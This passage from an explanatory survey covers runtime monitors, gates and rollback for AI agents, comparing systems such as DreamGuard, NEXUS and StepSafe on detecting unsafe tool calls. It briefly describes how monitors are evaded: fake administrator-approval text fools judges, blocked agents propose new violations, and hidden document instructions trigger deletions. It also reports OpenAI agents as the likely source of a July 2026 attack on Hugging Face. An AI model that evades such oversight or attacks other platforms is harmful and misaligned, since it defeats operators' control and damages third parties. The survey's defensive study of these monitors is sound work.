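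| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

No version improved on the unassisted agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. Vasudev and colleagues explain the pattern with two rates. The *recovery rate* is the share of failing runs that succeed with intervention, and the *disruption rate* is the share of successful runs that fail with it. Intervention raises the success rate when

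failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

In one round of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 correctly on its own. Intervention recovered 7 of the 42 failures (17 percent) and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes (19 percent). At those rates, intervention would have helped only if the agent had failed more than 53 percent of the time.

In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, the recovery rate was about 12 percent and the disruption rate about 56 percent, so the threshold was a failure rate of 82 percent. Qwen-3-8B failed in 89 percent of runs, so the rule correctly predicted a gain. In the full test with 202 tasks, the best version gained 2.8 percentage points. This is weak evidence, because that version was the best of four and its gain was smaller than the 4 points the test could reliably detect.

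The rule is simple arithmetic, so its usefulness depends on whether the rates measured in a pilot still hold in later use. A small pilot may not measure them well. With 50 tasks and a success rate of 11 percent, only five or six runs in each round could reveal a disruption. The study's combined counts for HotPotQA and GAIA do not help to check the rule, because they list more recoveries than disruptions for agents whose success rates did not rise.

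In *Learn then Bet* (2026), a coding agent succeeded in only 18.33 percent of runs. A monitor that stopped runs early saved 34 percent of the *tokens*, the units of text that a language model processes, and raised the share of delivered results that were correct to 21.59 percent. Its false-alarm rate was 13.64 percent, so it gave up about one correct solution in seven. The percentages are consistent with just 3 false alarms in 22 successful runs.

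### How a warning spoils a run

Every disruption that Vasudev and colleagues observed came from an intervention in the first two steps of a run that already had the right answer. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, for example, the agent immediately gave the correct answer, "Gweilo". After three interventions it gave the answer in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong. In other runs, an intervention prompted a search, the search triggered another intervention, and the agent used up its steps without answering. The share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3.3 to 46.1 percent.

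Waiting before intervening reduces this harm but can also remove the benefit. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, allowing interventions only after the fifth step gave a success rate of 53 percent, compared with 51 percent for the critic at its usual threshold and 57 percent without intervention. On ALFWorld, where early interventions had produced the gain, late ones left the success rate at 4.3 or 5.8 percent, no better than the 5.8 percent without intervention.

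Even a critic that intervened only in HotPotQA runs that were going to fail would have raised success by only 4.0 to 7.7 points. Running each task twice and keeping the better result would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points, but this requires a reliable way to tell which result is better. The interventions were very simple, and the standard warning did not tell the agent what was wrong.

### The same alarm with a better restart

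A coding agent can often keep useful work from an interrupted run. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of restart after the same alarms. A *cold restart* starts from nothing. The other kind clears the agent's conversation history but keeps the code changes from the interrupted run, which the agent can inspect, use or ignore.

With the agent Qwen3.6-27B and a threshold set to allow 25 percent false alarms, the results per 100 runs were roughly as follows.

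| | Cold restart | Restart with earlier changes |
|---|---|---|
| Failing runs stopped | 22.8 | 22.8 |
| Of these, now successful | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Successful runs stopped by mistake | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Of these, now failed | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Change in success rate | +0.2 points | +5.2 points |

The better restart rescued more failures than the cold restart, but most of its advantage came from doing less damage after false alarms. It could therefore work with a false-alarm rate that would be far too high for a robot that has to reset a room. However, it raised total token use by 44 percent, compared with 18 percent for the cold restart.

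Wang and colleagues also tested sending the agent advice from a stronger model without stopping the run. The advice raised the success rate of the weaker Qwen3.5-9B by 4.2 points but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.2 points. A developer who replaces an agent with a more capable one should therefore test the intervention again, even if the monitor still predicts failures well.

### Equal risk, different best response

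Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibration Is Not Control* that the probability of failure is often the wrong quantity to act on, however accurately it is estimated. It measures how likely the agent is to fail if it continues, but not whether doing something else would work better.

Their scoring for ALFWorld gives 1 point for success, −1 for failure and 0 for quitting. It subtracts 0.05 for handing over to a more capable system and 0.01 for each step. Suppose an agent has an 82 percent chance of failure in each of two situations, and that continuing or handing over would take ten more steps. The expected score for continuing is −0.74 in both. If the more capable system would succeed 90 percent of the time in the first situation, handing over has an expected score of 0.65 and is the best choice. If it would succeed only 10 percent of the time in the second, handing over has an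 expected score of −0.95, so the agent should quit and score 0. A monitor that receives only the 82 percent figure cannot make both choices correctly.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers returned agents to checkpoints in their runs and tried continuing, handing over and quitting from each. They measured *regret*, the average number of points lost compared with the best of the three. In the main test, agents handed over to ALFWorld's built-in expert planner. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46 percent of cases and quitting was best in 48 percent.

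One standard calibration method reduced the calibration error of the agent's own confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. This kind of calibration keeps the scores in the same order, so any threshold on the new scores separates the same situations as some threshold on the old ones.

With the same inputs, learning method and way of choosing thresholds, changing what the monitor learned to predict greatly reduced its regret. A monitor trained to predict failure had a regret of 0.513, compared with 0.094 for one trained to predict the value of a handover. Predicting the values of both continuing and handing over reduced regret to 0.069.

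They then tested trained controllers on 300 new tasks, with the language model GPT-5.4 taking over after a handover.

| Method | Success | Runs handed over | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 24.0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand over | 40.0% | 100% | −0.391 |
| Choose by predicted failure | 37.3% | 48.0% | −0.146 |
| Choose by predicted value of each action | 45.0% | 35.0% | 0.020 |
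| Quit after the first step | 0% | 0% | −0.010 |

The value-based controller succeeded more often with fewer handovers. But its average score was only 0.03 higher than the score for quitting immediately, because a failure lowers the score as much as a success raises it. The controller also quit in 28 percent of runs, and the test does not separate the benefit of better quitting from that of better handovers.

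The advantage depended on having a useful intervention. In the tests from saved points, choosing by value instead of predicted failure reduced regret by 0.396 on ALFWorld, where the expert could rescue many runs, and by 0.076 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. On mathematics problems and HotPotQA, where the intervention was only to have the same model check its answer, the reductions were 0.029 and 0.019 respectively, and the HotPotQA figure was compatible with no improvement.

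Training such a monitor requires trying the alternatives during development, which roughly doubled the time needed to collect data from each saved point. In a separate test, running only a quarter of the extra trials, chosen where the predictions were least certain, gave 92 percent of the benefit. If a system's actions cannot be replayed, its developers would need another way to learn what an intervention would have achieved.

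### What the tiers should optimise

When the costs and benefits of a response are known, it is worth using if

probability of failure > cost when unnecessary / (cost when unnecessary + benefit when needed)

The examples above give very different thresholds.

| Response | Cost when unnecessary | Benefit when needed | Minimum probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot restart, only time counts | 1.24 resets | 0.09 resets | 93% |
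| Robot restart, failure breaks something worth 10 resets | 2.8 resets | 5.1 resets | 36% |
| CheckVLA's repair | 2.8% of successes spoiled | 16.9% of failures rescued | 14% |

A single risk score with fixed cut-offs cannot be right for every response from a warning to an emergency stop. A tiered system should estimate the value of each response that can still succeed in the time left, and use the one with the highest value. It has to update these estimates during the run, because a restart becomes less useful as the time limit approaches and an emergency stop has no benefit once the damage is done.

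Letting the agent continue without help has to be one of the possible responses to an alarm. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents that operate websites and desktop applications. The agents corrected 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. An alarm about an error can therefore be correct even when the best response is to wait, though the study did not test any interventions. Some corrections took dozens of steps, so a system that waits needs a limit on how long it does so.

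The time limit for acting on an alarm depends on what the agent could do in the meantime. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same risk of failure but differ greatly in how easily the agent can recover from an error. Opening the wrong file is easy to reverse, so the system can let the agent continue. If an action can't be undone, any intervention has to come before the agent takes it.

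Developers should also compare each response to an alarm with a simple alternative that uses the same resources. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and giving every option the same number of attempts. Otherwise, a restart may look effective only because the agent got a second try.

A designer may reasonably refuse to decide how much lost time an injury is worth. The system can then keep the probability of injury below a fixed limit and choose the most valuable response that stays within it. If false alarms are too disruptive under that limit, the designer has to find a better monitor or a less disruptive response, or restrict where the agent operates.

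## Agents that act through software tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that send messages, edit files, query databases or run code. Equations of motion can predict a car's position in one second from its speed and steering, but no such equations exist for tool calls. The effect of deleting a folder, for example, depends on what the folder contains, who else uses it and whether a copy exists. A single call can also do all the harm at once. A car leaves the recoverable set before it hits a wall, whereas an agent that emails a customer list to the wrong address may show no sign of trouble until the message has been sent.

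One advantage of monitoring software agents is that a tool call can wait while the monitor computes, whereas a car keeps moving. For example, a file stays in place until the delete command runs. The time left to act is therefore usually better measured in steps before an irreversible effect than in seconds.

### Counting the window in steps

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu et al., 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. A monitor that recognises the danger when the agent proposes to move the file can intervene at the move or at the link, while one that needs to see the link request first can intervene only at the link. Once the link works, deleting it prevents further downloads but does not recover the copies people already have.

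This count assumes that each call waits for the monitor's verdict. If the monitor instead runs alongside the agent, a check takes seven seconds and the agent makes a call every two seconds, three more calls go out before the verdict arrives. In tests by Lin and colleagues, two guardrails that rely on a language model's reasoning took between 5 and 19 seconds per check. When calls wait, a slow monitor delays the agent, but the agent takes no further steps during the check. The delay still matters if something outside the agent sets a deadline, such as an auction or a failing server.

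### Tiers from reversibility, stakes and access

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) proposes monitoring such agents more strictly as the stakes rise, as their actions become harder to reverse, and as their tools and permissions let them do more. The paper is from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups.

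How easily an action can be reversed determines how late a response can still work. The stakes determine how many false alarms are worth accepting. Access determines which actions the monitor has to consider, because an agent with read-only permission can't delete a table. This protection works even if the monitor is inaccurate, so cutting unnecessary access is usually the easiest measure.

A designer could combine the three factors like this:

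| Tier | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Reading data that the task requires | Allow and keep a record |
| Medium | Editing a file that has a saved earlier version | Allow after an automatic check |
| High | Sending a message to a customer | Hold for a stronger monitor or a person |
| Highest | Deleting the only copy of a database | Require a person's approval, or remove the access |

A risk tier applies to an action in its context rather than to the tool. Reading a salary file may be harmless, but it makes the next email the agent sends riskier, because that email could disclose the salaries.

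### An agent cleans up a database

Suppose a company asks an agent to remove inactive accounts from a database of 200,000 customers. The agent finds 12,000 accounts that nobody has logged in to for two years. However, 900 of them belong to customers who pay by monthly invoice and never need to log in. A careful procedure has four steps:

| Step | What the agent does | What would undo it | Response |
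|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Lists the 12,000 accounts | Nothing to undo, if the data stay inside the system | Allow |
| 2. Staged change | Marks the accounts as inactive, so other programs ignore them | Removing the marks | Allow after checking the list |
| 3. Backup | Copies the marked accounts to storage that the agent cannot alter | Deleting the copy | Allow, then test that the copy can be restored |
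| 4. Deletion | Erases the marked accounts | Restoring the copy | Ask a person to confirm |

The mistake becomes visible once the list exists, so the monitor has three chances to catch it, at steps 2, 3 and 4. The staged change also gives people time to notice the mistake. If the marks stay in place for a month, the billing program will fail to find 900 customers, and removing the marks will solve the problem, though some invoices will be late. If the agent goes directly from reading to deletion, the monitor has only one chance and nobody can restore the accounts.

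The backup makes the deletion reversible only while the company keeps the copy, and it restores only the data. If deleting an account automatically sends the customer a farewell message, restoring the account doesn't withdraw the message. One call can therefore have several effects, and its tier should be based on the effect that is hardest to reverse.

### Pass, hold or block

DreamGuard, the monitor that Lin and colleagues built, estimates both whether the proposed action is harmful and whether the run is heading towards harm. It works in five stages:

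1. A language model turns the task, the latest observation and the proposed action into lists of numbers.
2. A smaller network combines them with a fixed-size summary of the run so far and predicts what the summary will be after the action.
3. From this prediction, one component estimates the *immediate hazard*, the risk that this action itself causes harm. Another estimates the *prefix risk*, which covers the whole run up to this point.
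4. The monitor smooths the prefix risk in two ways, with a running average that has a long memory and with an average over the last few steps.
5. It combines the immediate hazard and the two averages into one overall score.

The monitor blocks the action if the immediate hazard reaches one threshold. If it doesn't, the monitor holds the action if the overall score reaches a second threshold, and otherwise lets it pass. A hold interrupts the run for a cautious response when the evidence is weak or has built up gradually.

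The overall score uses a formula called *noisy-or*. Leaving out its adjustable weights, the score is

S = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

where p₁ is the immediate hazard and p₂ and p₃ are the two averages. If these are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the score is about 0.62, so several weak signs can trigger a hold even though none would do so alone. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds from safe runs, using the conformal calibration described in an earlier section.

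The monitor was tested on four sets of recorded runs. One set, SafetyDrift, contains runs in which risk builds up over several steps, while the other three mostly contain immediate dangers, such as instructions an attacker has hidden in a document.

| Test set | Unsafe runs with an alarm | Safe runs with an alarm | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 27 ms |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 34 ms |
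| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 23 ms |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 16 ms |

The SafetyDrift result is less certain than it looks because the percentages are consistent with only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs, and DreamGuard was trained on other runs from the same source. With the same thresholds, almost three in ten safe runs on AgentDojo triggered an alarm. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating the monitor with data from wherever it will operate.

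On SafetyDrift, the first intervention came before the first harmful action in 96.3 percent of unsafe runs, and the average lead was 3.63 steps. On ASSE-Security, the figures were 34.8 percent and 0.61 steps. A short lead can be enough, because blocking the harmful call itself prevents the harm if the call is held until the check finishes. Premature alarms also improve the results on this measure.

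The immediate hazard estimate helps the monitor catch unsafe runs, and the prefix risk estimate reduces false alarms. When the researchers removed the immediate hazard, the monitor caught only 37.5 percent of unsafe runs on ASSE-Security. Without the prefix risk, it caught slightly more than the full version (83.4 percent), but false alarms rose from 9.8 to 24.9 percent. In a live test with the language model GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard reached a safety rate of 72.9 percent and preserved 90.4 percent of the agent's usefulness. It cannot propose a safer action, so each intervention interrupts the task.

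### Rules first, then a risk score

In *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), the agent submits a plan before it calls any tools. For each step, the plan lists the tool, its inputs, the permissions it needs, its estimated cost, and whether the step is irreversible or involves sensitive data. The tiers above require nearly the same information.

Nine fixed rules look for problems such as missing permissions, irreversible actions, overspending, and commands that apply to everything matching a pattern. Another check searches the inputs for passwords and sensitive file names. Each finding has a severity. Separately, a simple statistical model estimates the plan's risk from nine features, such as its length and the number of irreversible steps. NEXUS then uses the first of these rules that applies:

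1. If there are two or more critical findings, block the plan.
2. If there is one critical finding, block the plan if its risk score is at least 0.75, and otherwise ask the user to confirm.
3. If there is a high-severity finding, ask the user to confirm.
4. If there is a medium-severity finding, return the plan to the agent for revision.
5. If the risk score is at least 0.70, ask the user to confirm.
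6. Otherwise, allow the plan.

If the plan to delete 12,000 accounts produced a single critical finding, a risk score of 0.8 would block it, while a score of 0.6 would send it to the user.

On 128 artificial test plans, adding the risk score to the rules did not change which plans NEXUS judged unsafe, but it improved the choice among the four responses. NEXUS chose the right response for 36.7 percent of plans with the rules alone and 64.1 percent with the score. The score changed the response from "confirm" to "block" for 35 plans, correctly in every case. But the researchers generated all the plans from nine templates, so the test plans resemble the training plans. Some plans may also be in more than one set, because the sizes given for the training, validation and test sets add up to 491, while the collection has only 428 plans.

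A harder test used 200 cases that avoided the words used in the rules. Of the 71 plans that NEXUS should have blocked, it blocked 30, sent 35 to the user and allowed 6. It never asked for a revision, although 40 plans needed one, and it allowed 15 of those. The language model GPT-4o chose the right response in 55.5 percent of cases, compared with 43.5 percent for NEXUS, but it took about 1.2 seconds per plan, while NEXUS had a median delay of 0.205 milliseconds. A designer could use NEXUS on every plan and GPT-4o only on doubtful ones.

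Some dangers are not visible in a plan. The AgentHarm test set contains 176 harmful and 176 harmless requests, which often need the same tools. NEXUS flagged about 124 of the harmful requests and about 120 of the harmless ones, so it barely distinguished the two. Hossain and colleagues recommend combining NEXUS with monitors that read the user's request.

NEXUS also missed harm spread over several turns of a conversation until the researchers gave it a memory of earlier permissions, costs and sensitive data. In 95 unsafe conversations they wrote for the test, it caught none of the critical turns without this memory and all of them with it, and it raised no false alarms in 25 legitimate conversations. They have not yet tested the memory on real conversations.

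### Training on labelled intervention windows

Most training data for such monitors labels a run or a step as safe or unsafe. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, add labels for when an intervention is useful. They mark three points in each unsafe run:

- The *signal* is the first step at which the risk is visible.
- The *boundary* is the step that breaks the rule.
- The *last preventable step* is the latest one at which an intervention still prevents the harm.

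Before each action, their monitor, StepSafe, decides whether to continue, ask for clarification or stop. During training, the score for each decision depends on the stage of the run:

| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe run, or before the signal | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if harm is preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
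| After the boundary, before the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the database example, the signal appears at step 2, when the monitor can detect that the list includes paying customers. Without a backup, the boundary and the last preventable step are both at step 4, the deletion. The best response at steps 2 and 3 is therefore to ask whether customers who pay by invoice count as inactive. At step 4, only stopping earns a positive score.

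The training compares several possible responses to the same step, so a correct decision to continue is not penalized if the monitor makes a mistake later. It also gives safe and risky steps equal total weight, because safe steps are far more common and would otherwise dominate the training.

To reduce false alarms, the monitor writes rules that explain why a recurring alarm was unnecessary. During training, a rule is kept only if it clears at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the similar real violations.

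The main results use *Youden's J*, a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms:

J = percentage of unsafe runs flagged + percentage of safe runs left alone − 100

The tests used 4,033 recorded runs from five collections. They scored each monitor by J, which is the percentage of unsafe runs it flagged plus the percentage of safe runs it left alone, minus 100. A perfect monitor scores 100, and one that flags everything or nothing scores zero. The smaller version of StepSafe, with 4 billion parameters, flagged 73.0 percent of unsafe runs and left 80.0 percent of safe runs alone, for a J of 53.0. The best earlier open-source monitor, StepGuard, scored 46.2.

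| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs left alone | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% | 30.8 |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% | 46.2 |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% | 53.0 |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0% | 74.9% | 55.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% | 66.6 |

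ShieldAgent missed the fewest failures but interrupted almost two-thirds of safe runs. Without special training, all four commercial language models tested scored higher than StepSafe. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, had labelled StepSafe's training data, and the larger StepSafe nearly matched its score. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard's J, calculated from the figures above, is 67.4, close to the smaller StepSafe's 66.9, although the two teams prepared the data differently.

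J weights a percentage point of missed failures the same as a percentage point of false alarms. It would be a poor way to choose a monitor for the deletion step, where a missed failure does far more harm than a question to the user.

The smaller version of StepSafe first intervened at the last step at which harm could still be prevented in 29.7 percent of unsafe runs, one step earlier in 29.4 percent, and earlier still in 19.5 percent. It intervened too late or never in 21.3 percent. StepSafe is probably much slower than NEXUS because it writes out its reasoning before each verdict, but intervening at the last preventable step is early enough if the tool call is held until the verdict.

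These tests used recorded runs, so they end at the first intervention and cannot show whether a live agent would accept it or look for another way to do the same thing.

### Which rules a gate can enforce

In *What Can Be Enforced?* (July 2026), Ray studies what any monitor of this kind could achieve. His theory concerns a *gate*, a safety filter that can also block a tool call outright. The gate should be *sound*, meaning that it never lets through a sequence of actions that breaks the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that it never changes a sequence that would have obeyed the rule.

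Ray first assumes that the gate has perfect answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether an address is on an approved list. His main theorem then states that a gate can be both sound and transparent only for a *safety property*, which is a rule whose every violation happens at a definite point and cannot be repaired afterwards. The gate must also have enough memory to recognise that point. "Never transfer more than 1,000 euros a day to one recipient" is such a rule, and the gate needs only a running total for each recipient. Other examples are "send nothing after the user withdraws permission" and "delete no account without a completed backup".

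Blocking is a safe default for these rules. A blocked action has no outside effect, so an agent that has obeyed the rule so far will still have obeyed it after the block. The gate can block at every step if necessary, even if that means blocking everything.

Ray's counterexample is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the agent may never send the confirmation, and the gate can't take the payment back. If the gate blocks the payment, it may interrupt a sequence in which the confirmation was about to follow. The rule is never broken at any particular moment, because the confirmation could still come later. A more powerful mechanism could hold the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation, but this fails if the agent needs the payment receipt to write the confirmation.

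A designer can sometimes replace such a duty with a prohibition. "Make no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed" is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it. This rule doesn't guarantee a confirmation, but it limits unconfirmed payments to one.

Blocking is also unsafe when conditions worsen without intervention. A gate that blocks every command to a cold store's cooling system breaks no rule about what the agent may do, but the food still spoils. Ray's theorem doesn't cover this kind of harm because it covers only the effects of the agent's actions. It also leaves out the time a block takes, further attempts by the agent and what the agent learns from being blocked.

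If rules can use two counters that go both up and down, no program can always determine in advance whether the rules could ever forbid anything. Ray proves that this check is always possible for a more limited rule language that still covers spending caps, quotas and withdrawn permissions.

### When the gate relies on a fallible judge

Many rules depend on questions that can't be answered with certainty, such as whether an email contains personal information. For these rules, the gate must rely on a *judge*, often a language model, that sometimes makes mistakes. Ray shows how to limit the probability of an unsafe run by calibrating the judge on known violations. In a simple version of the method, if a run has H steps and the acceptable probability of an unsafe run is δ, the judge's probability of missing a violation can be at most δ/H at each step.

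This can require a lot of data. For a 5 percent limit over 20 steps, the judge may miss at most 0.25 percent of violations per step. To certify that rate, the designer needs at least 399 examples of violations, even if the judge misses none of them. With fewer examples, the method's guarantee is still valid, but only because it blocks everything.

Ray found this in a test of 23 judges on short instructions from AgentDojo. At a limit of 5 percent for a single step, the calibrated gate blocked everything with every judge. The set contained only 35 violations, and half of them are too few to certify a rate below about 5.3 percent, so this result is weak evidence about the judges. At a limit of 10 percent, a gate using the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of harmless instructions.

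An attacker can also invalidate the guarantee by making violations look different from the calibration examples. When Ray added a short text claiming administrator approval, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

Ray also ran a live agent 949 times under each of three conditions: no gate, a gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge, and a gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

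| Gate | Calls blocked | Runs with a successful attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge prevented almost all attacks, but mostly by blocking almost everything. In a separate test, it could barely distinguish the user's instructions from those in untrusted tool output. The larger judge usually could distinguish them, but at the threshold Ray chose, its reduction in attacks was too small to rule out chance.

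Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. In a comparison on 389 matching tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the smaller judge's gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Some of these differences could be chance if the agent behaves differently each time it runs. But Ray also proves that two agents can look identical in recordings, yet when blocked, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Developers therefore can't tell from recordings alone how well a gate will work, and have to test it with the live agent.

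### Steering the agent to a safe alternative

Blocking an action leaves the agent without a next step. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that this can itself be dangerous, for example when an agent steering a car refuses to act in front of an obstacle. They adapt the safety filters described earlier to agents that observe the world through text.

The designer writes the safety rule as a function that must not become negative, such as the user's budget minus the total in a shopping cart. A language model with 1 billion parameters learns from simulated runs to predict the lowest value the function will reach after each action, assuming the best choices from then on. If the prediction for the agent's proposed action is not positive, the guardrail substitutes the action with the highest prediction.

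One of their shopping runs shows why looking ahead is necessary. A cart contains seven items costing $469.89 in total, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. The table follows an agent without a guardrail. The last column shows the lowest total the agent could still reach with its remaining removals.

| Removal | Price of the item removed | Total in the cart | Lowest total still possible |
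|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | $469.89 | $31.46 |
| 1 | $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| 2 | $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| 3 | $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| 4 | $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| 5 | $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

After the third removal, the agent is certain to miss its target by at least 99 cents, even though it has two removals left. Every removal lowers the total, so a monitor that checks only the immediate effect of each action would approve all five, while one that tracks the recoverable set would replace the third. With the guardrail, the agent started from the same cart and reached a final total of $40.94.

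The guardrail kept seven of eight test carts within the budget. Three small language models without it each kept four or five within the budget, while GPT-4o also kept seven without special training. This is weak evidence because the test had only eight carts.

In the larger driving test, the agent steered a simulated car between obstacles using written descriptions of their positions. When the guardrail's own model chose every action, the car reached its goal in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 39.5 percent for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. A version with direct access to the car's true position reached the goal in 85.2 percent of runs, so working from text lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

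Pandya and colleagues then used the same guardrail to protect three different driving agents, without access to their internal workings. It gave the highest success rate for all three. A monitor that could only stop the agent had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation. The car reached its goal no more often with this monitor than without one. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, because the monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash and so raised the alarm too late.

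The guardrail can also advise a driver. In another test, it advised a language model playing a human driver when the model's intended action looked dangerous. The success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent, and the guardrail gave advice at 62.1 percent of steps. With a simulated driver who heeded only urgent warnings, the success rate rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. In these tests, a separate system supplied the correct direction, so the guardrail only had to word the advice persuasively.

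The guardrail tends to overestimate its ability to recover. In the main driving test, it identified only 56 percent of the actions from which its recovery would fail. The method also learns a single fixed rule and needs a simulator that predicts consequences reliably, which is easy to build for a shopping cart but not for a company's whole network of databases, programs and customers.

### What checkpoints and rollback can undo

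Another way to recover is *rollback*, which means restoring an earlier state from a saved copy, called a *checkpoint*. Rollback works well for changes that stay inside a system the operator controls, but less well once other people or programs have reacted to them.

| Action | What the operator can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file with saved versions | The earlier text | Effects of any program that has already used the new version |
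| Changing a database inside an unfinished transaction | All the data in the transaction | Messages sent to other systems in the meantime |
| Deleting accounts after a backup | The accounts as they were at the backup | Loss of any later changes to them |
| Making a payment | Perhaps the money, if the recipient or bank agrees | Fees, delay and the risk of a refusal |
| Sending out a password | Security, by changing the password | Anything the recipient did before the change |

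A *transaction* is a group of database changes that take effect together or not at all. A monitor can inspect the result before it becomes permanent. In the cleanup example, the agent could delete the accounts inside a transaction, and the monitor could cancel the transaction on finding that 900 of the accounts have unpaid invoices. The database may lock the affected data until the transaction ends, so transactions suit a check of a few seconds better than a review that takes all day.

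Rolling back an agent's actions can also do damage. Suppose the agent makes a full backup of the database at 9:00 and deletes 900 accounts by mistake at 9:05, and nobody notices until noon. If customers place 100 orders an hour, restoring the whole database would erase about 300 new orders. Restoring only the deleted accounts would avoid this, but the operator needs to know which ones they were. A rollback therefore needs its own risk tier and a detailed record of the agent's actions.

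The backup must also be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can delete both the data and the backup can make its mistake permanent. If a hidden instruction in a document caused the deletion, that instruction may still be in the agent's conversation history after the data is restored, and the agent may follow it again. The operator has to clear the history or replace the agent before letting it continue.

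### Detection after the fact

Rollback works only if somebody detects the problem while the copies still exist, and detection can take days. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July, nine days after the attack began.

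This is how long OpenAI took to trace the attack to its source, not how long a monitor took to check an action, so it isn't comparable to the millisecond delays above. But it shows how long an operator can remain unaware of what its agents have done. In nine days, a single agent that makes one call every two seconds would make almost 390,000 calls.

An operator that keeps daily copies for a week would have had none from before 11 July when it learned on 20 July that its agents were involved. Operators therefore need to keep copies and activity records for longer than they expect the slowest detection to take. Keeping copies for longer doesn't help with effects outside the operator's own systems, such as data taken from another company, so the intervention has to come before the tool call.
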